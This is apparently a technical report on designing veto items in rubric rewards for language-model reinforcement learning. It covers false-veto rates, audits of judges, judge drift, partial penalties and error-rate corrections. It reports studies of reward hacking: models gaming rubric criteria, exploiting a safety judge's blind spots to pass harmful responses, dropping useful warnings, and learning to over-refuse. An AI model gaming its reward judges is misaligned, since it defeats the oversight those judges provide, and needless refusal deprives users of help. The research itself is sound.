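How low the false-veto rate has to be depends on what the veto achieves. Let f be the false-veto rate and b the base rate, as before. Suppose that zeroing a real violation brings some benefit compared with an ordinary deduction, and that zeroing a good response has some cost. Out of all responses, the item correctly vetoes a share of recall × b and wrongly vetoes a share of f × (1 − b). The veto pays if

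recall × b × benefit > f × (1 − b) × cost

Solving for f gives the highest acceptable false-veto rate:

f < recall × (benefit / cost) × b / (1 − b)

With a base rate of 2 percent, a recall of 90 percent and equal benefit and cost, the limit is 0.9 × 0.02 / 0.98, or 1.8 percent. If the benefit is five times the cost, as it might be for dangerous medical advice, the limit is 9.2 percent.

| Base rate | Limit if benefit equals cost | Limit if benefit is five times the cost |
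|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.0% | 50.0% |
| 5% | 4.7% | 23.7% |
| 2% | 1.8% | 9.2% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 4.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.45% |

The rule is equivalent to requiring veto precision above cost / (benefit + cost). This threshold is 50 percent if benefit and cost are equal, and about 17 percent if the benefit is five times the cost. A developer can check veto precision during training by reading a sample of vetoed responses.

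For rare faults, reducing false vetoes usually helps more than catching the last few violations. At a base rate of 2 percent, if a false veto does as much harm as a correct one does good, raising recall from 90 to 100 percent moves the limit on false vetoes only from 1.8 to 2.0 percent. *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* cites a similar argument by Reizinger and Brendel that a verifier's fitness for deployment depends on its false-positive rate rather than its recall.

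The rule also needs the base rate, which the firing rate alone does not give. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a judge's measured error rates to correct the overall score it reports. The equivalent correction for a veto item is

b = (firing rate − f) / (recall − f)

If an item fires on 3.9 percent of responses, with a false-veto rate of 3 percent and a recall of 90 percent, the base rate is about 1 percent. But if the false-veto rate is 2 percent, the same firing rate implies a base rate of about 2 percent. Because a small error in the audit can double the estimate, reading some responses directly is safer.

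Nobody can measure the benefit and cost exactly. The rule also treats each response separately, although under GRPO a false veto also distorts the rest of the group, and it doesn't account for which good responses lose their credit. The hypothetical audit below of four items for the fever prompt shows how these considerations combine. It uses 300 clean answers, 30 of which warn against aspirin, and 60 relevant violations for each item. It assumes a base rate of 2 percent and a benefit five times the cost.

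| Candidate item | False vetoes | Violations caught | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to give more than 30 mg of paracetamol per kilogram at one time | 0 | 57 | Grant the veto |
| Recommends aspirin | 9, all on warnings | 59 | Reword and retest |
| Gives unsafe advice | 24 | 54 | Demote |
| Mentions aspirin | 30, all on warnings | 60 | Drop |

The dose item is well within its limit even at the upper bound of 1 percent. The item about recommending aspirin has a false-veto rate of only 3 percent, but it vetoes 30 percent of the answers that contain the warning. That is far above the 12.5 percent at which leaving the warning out earned more in the earlier example, so the item needs clearer wording or a second check of the quoted sentence.

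"Gives unsafe advice" has an estimated false-veto rate of 8 percent (24 of 300), just under its limit of 9.2 percent. The upper bound is about 11 percent, however, so the audit has not shown that the veto is worth using. The item can still deduct points as an ordinary criterion. "Mentions aspirin" catches every violation, but it would also veto a useful warning that mentions aspirin, and the rubric already has a better item for the same danger.

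### Items written for a single prompt

MagicSchool's evaluators each apply to many requests, so a large test of each one is worthwhile. But most rubric items are written for one prompt. Suppose a training set has 9,000 prompts with one veto item each, and a developer wants to test each item on 300 clean responses. That takes 2.7 million verdicts, which would cost only about $340 at the price in *Autorubric*'s demonstration. But if the items vetoed just 1 percent of the responses, people would have 27,000 vetoes to read.

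Yu and colleagues use a test that takes much less effort. When a trustworthy reference answer exists, they instruct the model that writes the rubric to check that the answer satisfies every essential criterion, since failing one can reduce the whole reward to zero. If the reference fails an essential criterion, the model is told to treat that criterion as wrong or superfluous. Several models also draft rubrics independently, and another model merges them, keeping only the criteria that most drafts support. This should remove many requirements that a single model invented.

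The reference check would catch an item such as "The response does not mention aspirin" if the reference contains the warning. But passing the check is only weak evidence that an item won't veto other good answers. An item that vetoes half of all good responses has a 50 percent chance of passing when tested on one of them, and a 3 percent chance when tested on five independent ones, so a few varied references would make the test much stronger. The model that writes the rubric also runs the check, and the judge used in training may read the criterion differently.

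*FinProBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial agents, also tests whether each rubric distinguishes an expert's document from degraded or model-written versions. Two evaluators then score the same document independently, and the developers revise or remove criteria on which the evaluators often disagree.

Agreement among judges can also screen items without human labels. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) gives each criterion a reliability score based on how often judges agree on it, and needs at least three judges for the score to be informative. On one dataset, removing low-scoring criteria raised agreement with human labels from 0.604 to 0.743. But the judges still marked 56 to 63 percent of criteria as met, compared with 47 percent for the human labels, and filtering did not fully remove this mismatch. Low agreement is a good reason to withhold a veto, but an item with high agreement still needs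 another check before it gets one, because the judges may share a mistake.

### CARE's audit of new veto items

CARE creates veto items during training, which leaves little opportunity to test each one by hand. A veto also amplifies any mistake in its item, so Li and colleagues audited the decisions that led to new items. They checked whether the model had really gamed a criterion and whether the added constraint was appropriate.

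The decisions depend on reference answers that GPT-4.1 wrote in advance, so the researchers checked those first. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 examined 10,000 references for unmet criteria, false claims and unsafe content. Both accepted 93.8 percent, and the researchers chose their 9,000 training prompts only from this group. People then checked 200 of the remaining references and accepted 199.

The same two models next audited every decision in which CARE had detected gaming and changed the rubric. Human annotators audited 200 of these cases. The researchers repeated the audit with a version of CARE that had to detect gaming without reference answers, to find out how much those answers helped.

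| Audit result | With a reference answer | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Both models agreed with the decision | 95.2% | 65.3% |
| The models disagreed with each other | 0.5% | 17.1% |
| Both models rejected the decision | 4.3% | 17.6% |
| Human agreement | 99.1% | 67.1% |

Without a reference answer, about a third of the decisions were doubtful, and human annotators objected about as often as the models did. A judge with no reference has to guess what a good answer would look like, and may mistake an unusual but legitimate response for a trick. In the case of the Python "script", a reference answer containing a sports broadcast script makes the misunderstanding obvious.

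The training results also show that unreliable repairs can be worse than none. On InfoBench, a test of instruction following, a version of CARE that only repaired gamed criteria scored 82.9 with reference answers but 77.4 without them. Ordinary rubric training, with no added veto items, scored 81.2. The unreliable repairs still helped on another benchmark, Arena-Hard (4.4 compared with 2.0). The experiment does not separate the harm done by wrong veto items from that done by wrongly rewritten criteria.

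This is the most thorough published audit of veto items in rubric training, but the 95.2 percent figure does not measure how often the items fire correctly. An auditor can agree that a response gamed the rubric and still miss that the new item is too broad, as CARE's Arabic-only item is. Measuring how often new items misfire would require running them on other good responses to the same prompts.

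CARE's schedule leaves time for such a test, because a revised rubric takes effect only when its prompt next appears in training, on average about 94 steps later. Before then, the system could run a new veto item on the reference answer and several good responses to the same prompt. If the item vetoed any of them, it could enter the rubric as an ordinary criterion until someone had reviewed it.

### Why an audit expires

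An audit measures a judge's errors on one set of responses, but training changes the responses. Suppose a judge wrongly vetoes 10 percent of answers that warn against aspirin and no other clean answers. If a tenth of the answers contain the warning when training begins, the false-veto rate is 1 percent. As the model learns to write more complete answers, that share might rise to 60 percent, which would raise the false-veto rate to 6 percent without any change in the judge. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this judge drift, meaning that as the cases change, a fixed judge agrees less with the people whose standards it should apply.

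Gupta and Joshi point out that almost all published error rates come from fixed collections of responses. They recommend measuring both kinds of error on the trained model's own outputs, at the start and end of training. They also report that during training on medical rubrics, the share of newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly rose from 39 to 65 percent under a weak judge, but showed no such trend under a strong one. For a similar reason, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends estimating a judge's accuracy separately for each model it grades before using one set of labels for several models.

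The judge can change too, and much more suddenly. An update cut the pass rate of MagicSchool's factual accuracy evaluator from 97 to 11 percent in a day. If that evaluator had been a veto item with independent errors, 39 percent of groups of eight responses would then have lost all their rewards. In another 39 percent, only one response would have kept its reward, and GRPO would have given it the highest possible advantage however poor it was.

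Smaller updates are also risky. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested the hypothesis that agreement with human scores would stay about the same across five version changes in judges that score essays. None of the five passed the equivalence test. Agreement improved from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by a larger amount from 4.5 to 4.6. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), the update from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 led the judge to give 93 percent of research proposals the same score. A newer judge may be better overall but still need a new audit before it can veto anything.

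A developer can avoid some of this by running a fixed copy of an open-weight judge, since a hosted model may change while its name stays the same. Rerunning the same small set of old responses every day will reveal a change in the judge, but not errors on new kinds of response. To find those, someone has to read a sample of recent vetoes to estimate the current precision, and a sample of passes to check for missed violations.

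A reworded item also needs to be tested on new cases, not just the old ones. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), one revised rubric passed a check against labelled examples, but only 70.8 percent of correct reports then passed under it, compared with 95.8 percent under the original. The check could catch only the problems that its examples covered. Each false veto found during training should therefore be added to the clean test set, and each missed violation to the set of violations, so that the next version of the item is tested on both.

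## Removing part of the credit instead of all of it

An item that passes an audit will still veto some good responses. A developer can limit the effect of each mistake by letting a triggered veto remove only part of the reward. But the formula applies the same reduction to false and correct vetoes, so responses with real violations also keep part of their reward.

### Four formulas and one false veto

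Suppose a clean answer to the fever prompt has earned r = 0.8, but the judge wrongly flags it for recommending aspirin. A hard gate then lowers its reward to 0.

A capped penalty subtracts a fixed amount d for each veto item that fires, up to a limit c:

reward = r − min(c, d × number of items that fired)

With d = 0.3 and c = 0.5, one false veto leaves the answer with 0.5, and five leave it with 0.3. *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (Massoudi, Apaza and colleagues, 2026) uses a penalty of this form in one part of a reward for computer programs, deducting 0.03 per violation up to a limit of 0.2.

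A veto can also apply to one dimension, as in OG-Rank and RUBAS. The developer sorts the criteria into groups with shares W₁, W₂ and so on of the total weight:

reward = W₁g₁r₁ + W₂g₂r₂ + …

Each r is the share of a group's criteria that the response meets, and each g is 0 if that group's veto fires and 1 otherwise. If safety carries 30 percent of the weight and the answer meets every safety criterion, a false safety veto lowers the reward by 0.3, from 0.8 to 0.5.

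The third formula uses the judge's probability q that the response committed the violation:

reward = r × (1 − q)

If the judge's confidence is 60 percent, the answer keeps 0.32. At 97 percent, it keeps only 0.02, so this formula helps with low-confidence mistakes but hardly at all with confident ones.

The fourth corrects the verdict for the judge's known error rates. Let s be 1 for a pass and 0 for a veto, f the false-veto rate and m the share of real violations that the judge misses:

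reward = r × (s − m) / (1 − m − f)

At the usual rates of 3 and 10 percent, the falsely vetoed answer gets −0.09, which is worse than under the hard gate. The formula offsets this by giving a slightly higher reward for each pass.

The table compares these results with the reward for answer B, which really does recommend aspirin and earns 0.9 before the veto.

| Design | Clean answer worth 0.8, falsely vetoed | Answer B, correctly vetoed |
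|---|---|---|
| Hard gate | 0 | 0 |
| Capped penalty, 0.3 per item | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Veto on the safety dimension only | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Probability multiplier, judge 60% sure | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Probability multiplier, judge 97% sure | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Correction for known error rates | −0.09 | −0.10 |

Answer C, which is safe but incomplete, earns 0.6. The aspirin answer earns the same score under the capped penalty and a higher one under the veto on the safety dimension. Both designs again let good content compensate for dangerous advice, though less than a plain sum does.

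### Choosing the size of the deduction

In the fever example's group of four answers, deducting 0.3 gives B an advantage of only −0.23, so GRPO barely discourages it. Deducting 0.5 lowers the advantage to −1.18, the lowest in the group, and the hard gate lowers it to −1.61. The 0.5 deduction therefore gives the aspirin answer most of the negative advantage that the hard gate does, and a good answer would still keep 0.3 after a false veto.

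A smaller deduction also protects good responses that the judge misreads. In the earlier group of eight, a false veto on the best response gave it an advantage of −2.43, whereas a deduction of 0.3 would give it −0.63. Its advantage would avoid turning negative only if the deduction were at most 0.23, but then a response that earned 0.9 and really contained the violation would also lose no more than 0.23. As before, a smaller deduction doesn't help under standard GRPO if the responses would otherwise tie.

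Partial deductions are most useful against systematic errors. In the earlier example, the aspirin warning earned 0.1 of credit, but under a hard gate a model scored higher on average by dropping it once the judge vetoed more than 12.5 percent of the answers that contained it. If a veto removes d instead of all the credit, that threshold becomes 0.1 / d. With d = 0.3 it is 33 percent, so the model would still score higher by keeping the warning if the judge vetoed 30 percent of those answers.

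The probability multiplier can make this problem worse. Suppose the judge assigns a 20 percent probability that each answer with the warning recommends aspirin. A hard gate that fires above 50 percent would leave these answers at 0.8, but the multiplier reduces them to 0.64. Answers without the warning get 0.7, so the model learns to leave out useful advice.

A developer can avoid this by ignoring probabilities below one half:

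reward = r × min(1, 2 × (1 − q))

An answer at 20 percent then keeps all its credit, one at 60 percent keeps 80 percent, and one at 97 percent keeps 6 percent.

Making the deduction smaller doesn't justify using a veto item that is usually wrong. If halving the deduction halves both the benefit of a correct veto and the harm of a false one, the item still needs the same precision to be worth using.

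### Where hard gates trained better models

CARE offers the most relevant comparison because a language model judged its veto items. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base twice with the part of their method that adds prohibitions against tricks. Violating a prohibition cancelled the reward in one run, while in the other each prohibition was just one more criterion in the average.

| Benchmark | Veto | Weighted average |
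|---|---|---|
| InfoBench | 82.9 | 80.8 |
| Arena-Hard | 5.3 | 3.4 |
| Arena-Hard, adjusted for style | 9.3 | 5.1 |
| FollowBench, share of instructions followed | 74.6 | 72.7 |

The veto scored higher than averaging on every benchmark. On InfoBench, the version with averaging scored slightly below ordinary rubric training without the new prohibitions (81.2), so the prohibitions seem to have helped there only with the veto. However, the comparison covers one model, and Li and colleagues report no repeated runs for it.

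The decisions behind these veto items were also mostly reliable in CARE's audit. Decisions were often doubtful in the version without reference answers, but nobody trained that version with averaging instead of vetoes. Doing so would have shown whether a gentler penalty is better when the items are unreliable.

*H2R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026) compares three ways of combining scores for correctness and reasoning on mathematics problems, most of which require a proof. A correct proof earns 0.6 plus up to 0.4 for the quality of its reasoning. A wrong proof earns nothing under the hard gate, while under the soft gate it keeps some credit for reasoning. The version without a gate adds the two scores.

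| Gate | Test problems solved | Wrong proofs with a reasoning score of 3 or more out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 45.65% | 0% |
| Soft | 41.30% | 18.7% |
| None | 39.13% | 34.2% |

On the test set of only 46 problems, the hard gate's lead is two problems over the soft gate and three over no gate. Three runs with the hard gate solved 20, 21 and 22 problems, so chance could explain much of that lead.

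The small group size may also have favoured the hard gate. Tu and colleagues sampled only two responses per problem, and in a group of two, GRPO gives the better response an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, however small the gap between their rewards. When both proofs are wrong, the hard gate produces a tie and no update. Any credit for reasoning breaks the tie, and a full-size update then trains the model to write more like the wrong proof that reads better. In a group of 16 that also contained correct proofs, partial credit for wrong ones would do less harm.

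Massoudi and colleagues report the largest advantage for a hard gate. Their model, Hero, writes programs that select the best combination of items under strict constraints, such as that two items can't appear together. The hard gate sets a selection's quality score to zero if it breaks any constraint. The soft gate subtracts 0.15 per broken constraint, so a selection worth 0.8 with one violation keeps 0.65. Over three training runs, Hero met every constraint on 97.83 percent of test problems with the hard gate and 57.40 percent with the soft one.

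The soft penalty was probably too small. Breaking a constraint can raise the quality score, since it allows combinations that the rules forbid, and whenever that gain exceeds the 0.15 penalty, the total reward goes up. A partial penalty has to be larger than the most a violation can add to the score. Recommending aspirin gains no points on the other fever criteria, so a moderate penalty might work better there. Massoudi and colleagues tried only one penalty size, so their result doesn't show that a larger one would fail.

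Hero's hard gate cancelled only the quality score, which had a weight of 0.7. Another part of the reward used the capped penalty described above, so a program that broke one constraint still scored better than one that broke five. Because each group contained 64 programs, about 86 percent of groups included at least one valid solution. With eight responses per group, more groups would have had no valid solution to learn from.

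The recipe was also sensitive to how the researchers scaled the quality score. When they changed only the scaling, the hard-gate version met all constraints on 57.5, 55.2 and 98.5 percent of problems in three runs.

Neither study tests a gate with many false vetoes. A program counts Hero's violations, so a veto there is almost always correct. A language model, o3-mini, judges the proofs by comparing each one with a human-written solution, and it agreed with human graders on 19 of 20 randomly chosen responses. These experiments show what a hard gate gains when the verdicts are reliable, but they give little evidence of what it loses when the judge vetoes one good response in seven.

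### Failure clauses and smooth penalties

The grouped rubrics in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* give partial evidence for limiting a veto to part of the credit, since a failure clause or an unmet criterion cancels only its own group's credit. With two to five groups, a wrongly triggered clause removes between a fifth and half of the total weight on average.

The failure clauses do penalize faults that the criteria don't cover. When the experimenters added an unnecessary high-risk test to answers from the untrained model, the reward rose by 0.3 points under a weighted sum, because no criterion penalized the test, but fell by 5.8 points under the grouped rubric with failure clauses.

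The clauses had a modest effect on the trained model. Removing them lowered the score on the physicians' criteria from 36.8 to 34.5 and left rubric coverage almost unchanged. The drop is about as large as the variation among three runs with the clauses (a standard deviation of 2.7 points).

For this rubric, a developer could also give partial credit within each group with little apparent loss in score. A version with four levels of credit per group scored 36.3, compared with 36.8 for the all-or-nothing rule, a gap small enough that the experimenters don't claim an advantage for the stricter rule. Merging everything into a single group scored 36.9 on the physicians' criteria, but it reduced coverage from 35.0 to 33.5, and in about two thirds of the sampled groups of responses, every response got the same reward.

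The judge reads the criteria and the failure clause together and returns one verdict per group, so an auditor can't tell from the verdict alone whether the judge applied the clause by mistake or overlooked a criterion. Separate verdicts for the criteria and the clause would make false vetoes easier to count.

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, a different team from CARE's, compare smooth and abrupt penalties for long responses. Their smooth version multiplies the reward:

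reward = r × 1 / (1 + α × length / average length in the group)

The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. In the abrupt version, the length penalty applies only if the reward exceeds a threshold. In chat model training, the smooth version matched the reward of standard GRPO, while the abrupt version fell short of it at every threshold tested and produced overly short responses. The paper attributes this to the jump at the threshold. If the threshold is 0.7, a response that improves from 0.69 to 0.71 incurs a penalty and may end up with less reward than before.

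This supports avoiding sharp cut-offs in a judge's probability, since a change from 49 to 51 percent shouldn't remove all of a response's credit. However, the abrupt gate switched on a penalty for good responses instead of cancelling credit for bad ones, so this wasn't a test of vetoes. The penalties were also tiny. At the strength used for chat, a response of twice the average length lost about 0.13 percent more of its reward than one of average length.

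### Rewards based on the judge's probability

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, tested the probability formula more directly. They used Jev, a commercial judge that returns a probability instead of text, to train Llama-3.1-8B to respond safely to harmful requests. In one version, the reward for a response to a harmful request was 1 − q, where q is the probability that the response helps cause harm. In the other, it was 1 if q was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. They ran each version twice, and the table gives both results.

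| Measure | Untrained | Probability | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks on HarmBench, a safety test | 28.7% | 4.0%, 15.3% | 16.3%, 16.7% |
| Refusals of safe prompts (XSTest) | 8.0% | 6.0%, 7.2% | 4.8%, 2.8% |
| Refusals of borderline prompts (OR-Bench-Hard) | 28.7% | 25.6%, 15.7% | 9.0%, 24.0% |
| Win rate against the untrained model on general instructions | 50% | 22.7%, 34.1% | 27.5%, 33.9% |

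The probability reward did much better than the binary reward on HarmBench in one run and only slightly better in the other, but the binary reward led to fewer refusals of safe prompts. Both rewards made the model less helpful. Adding a helpfulness score for harmless prompts to the probability reward fixed the loss of helpfulness for Llama, which then beat the untrained model in 59.4 and 53.2 percent of comparisons and let through at most 3.3 percent of attacks. A second model, Qwen2.5-7B, still lost more comparisons than it won.

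With the binary reward, all eight responses had the same reward in 92 percent of groups for harmful prompts. The probability reward lowered this share to between 70 and 75 percent, which gave GRPO more groups to learn from. Some of the additional differences may be meaningless, since standard GRPO amplifies even a gap between 1 and 2 percent among responses when their rewards are otherwise the same.

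The model also appears to have learned to exploit Jev's mistakes under the binary reward. Lee and colleagues counted responses to harmful prompts that another judge labeled harmful but Jev passed with at least 93 percent confidence. The share of such responses rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two binary runs and fell from 1.48 to 0.54 percent in the main probability run. The true amount of harm is uncertain, because people who checked such cases from other probability runs judged only about one in eight harmful.

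All of this concerns missed violations. In a test on human-labelled responses, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses but never confidently flagged a harmless one. With a judge like this, the probability multiplier would leave a falsely vetoed response at least 7 percent of its credit, and often more. With a judge that confidently flags harmless responses, it could leave them less than that.

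One variant of the experiment more closely resembles false vetoes. When Jev's confidence was below 93 percent, GPT-4o-mini's yes-or-no verdict became the reward. In the human-checked sample, GPT-4o-mini flagged 58.1 percent of the harmless responses in this low-confidence range. The Llama models trained this way refused 49.7 and 39.3 percent of borderline prompts, compared with 25.6 and 15.7 percent with the probability reward. Many wrongly cancelled rewards could have taught the model to refuse too often, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause, and Qwen's refusals rose in one run and fell in the other. Replacing an uncertain judge's probability with a second judge's yes-or-no verdict is still risky when the second judge flags so many harmless responses.

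### Correcting for a known error rate

The fourth formula applies a method Cai and colleagues designed for mathematics answers that a checker marks right or wrong. Their backward correction replaces each verdict with a value that is correct on average. At the error rates used above, a pass counts as 1.034 and a veto as −0.115. A clean response worth 0.8 therefore gets 0.828 in 97 percent of cases and −0.092 in the other 3 percent, which averages to 0.8.

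With the correction, the average is correct, but each false veto does slightly more damage. In the group of eight, the advantage of the wrongly vetoed best response falls from −2.43 to −2.48. The correction therefore doesn't address the main harm of a rare false veto, which is the noise it adds to the comparison within a group.

The correction's effect also depends on where the program applies it. If one verdict makes up the whole reward and the judge's error rates are the same for every response, the correction only shifts and rescales the rewards, and GRPO undoes this when it calculates the advantages. With vetoes, the program has to correct each verdict before multiplying it by r.

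The forward correction instead weights each response's contribution to the update by f for a pass and f − 1 for a veto, or 0.03 and −0.97 in this example. Clean responses then have an average weight of zero and violating ones an average of −0.87, which pushes the model away from violations 87 percent as strongly as a perfect judge would. This version requires only the false-veto rate. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, both corrections improved on uncorrected training, and the forward one led to faster learning and worked better when error rates were high.

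This weighting doesn't carry over directly to a rubric with a veto. Because the weight averages zero for clean responses, multiplying it by r would erase the average difference between a clean response worth 0.8 and one worth 0.5. A developer could add the weight to r instead, but then a veto would be an ordinary additive penalty that lowers the reward by a fixed amount relative to a pass, and good content could offset it.

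Both corrections also assume that the error rate is the same for all clean responses. In the earlier case, the judge vetoes 30 percent of the clean answers with the aspirin warning and none of those without it, or 3 percent of clean answers overall. If the backward correction uses the overall rate, clean answers average 0.55 with the warning and 0.72 without it, so the model still learns to leave the warning out. Separate rates would give the correct averages, 0.8 with the warning and 0.7 without it. But a developer who knows that the warning causes the errors can usually reword the item, which is simpler.

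Cai and colleagues estimate the rate of wrong rejections during training with an appeals step, in which a small language model rechecks answers that a rule-based checker rejected. For a veto item, the estimate would be

f ≈ overturned vetoes / (overturned vetoes + passes)

In the earlier example with 10,000 responses and a base rate of 5 percent, the judge issues 735 vetoes, of which 285 are false. If an appeals judge rechecks only the vetoed responses, about 7 percent of the total, and finds all 285 false vetoes, the estimated false positive rate is 3.0 percent. Repeating the calculation throughout training would also show when the rate changes.

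The appeals step suits mathematics because a language model can recognize that 0.5 equals 1/2 when a rule-based checker can't. On a veto item, the first judge is usually a language model too, and a second one may misread the same sentences. If it repeats half of the first judge's mistakes, the estimate drops to 1.5 percent. Appeals also cover only vetoed responses, not those that passed, so the backward correction would still need a separate estimate of missed violations. When a reliable appeals judge overturns a veto, the system can restore that response's credit, which corrects the individual error as well as the average.
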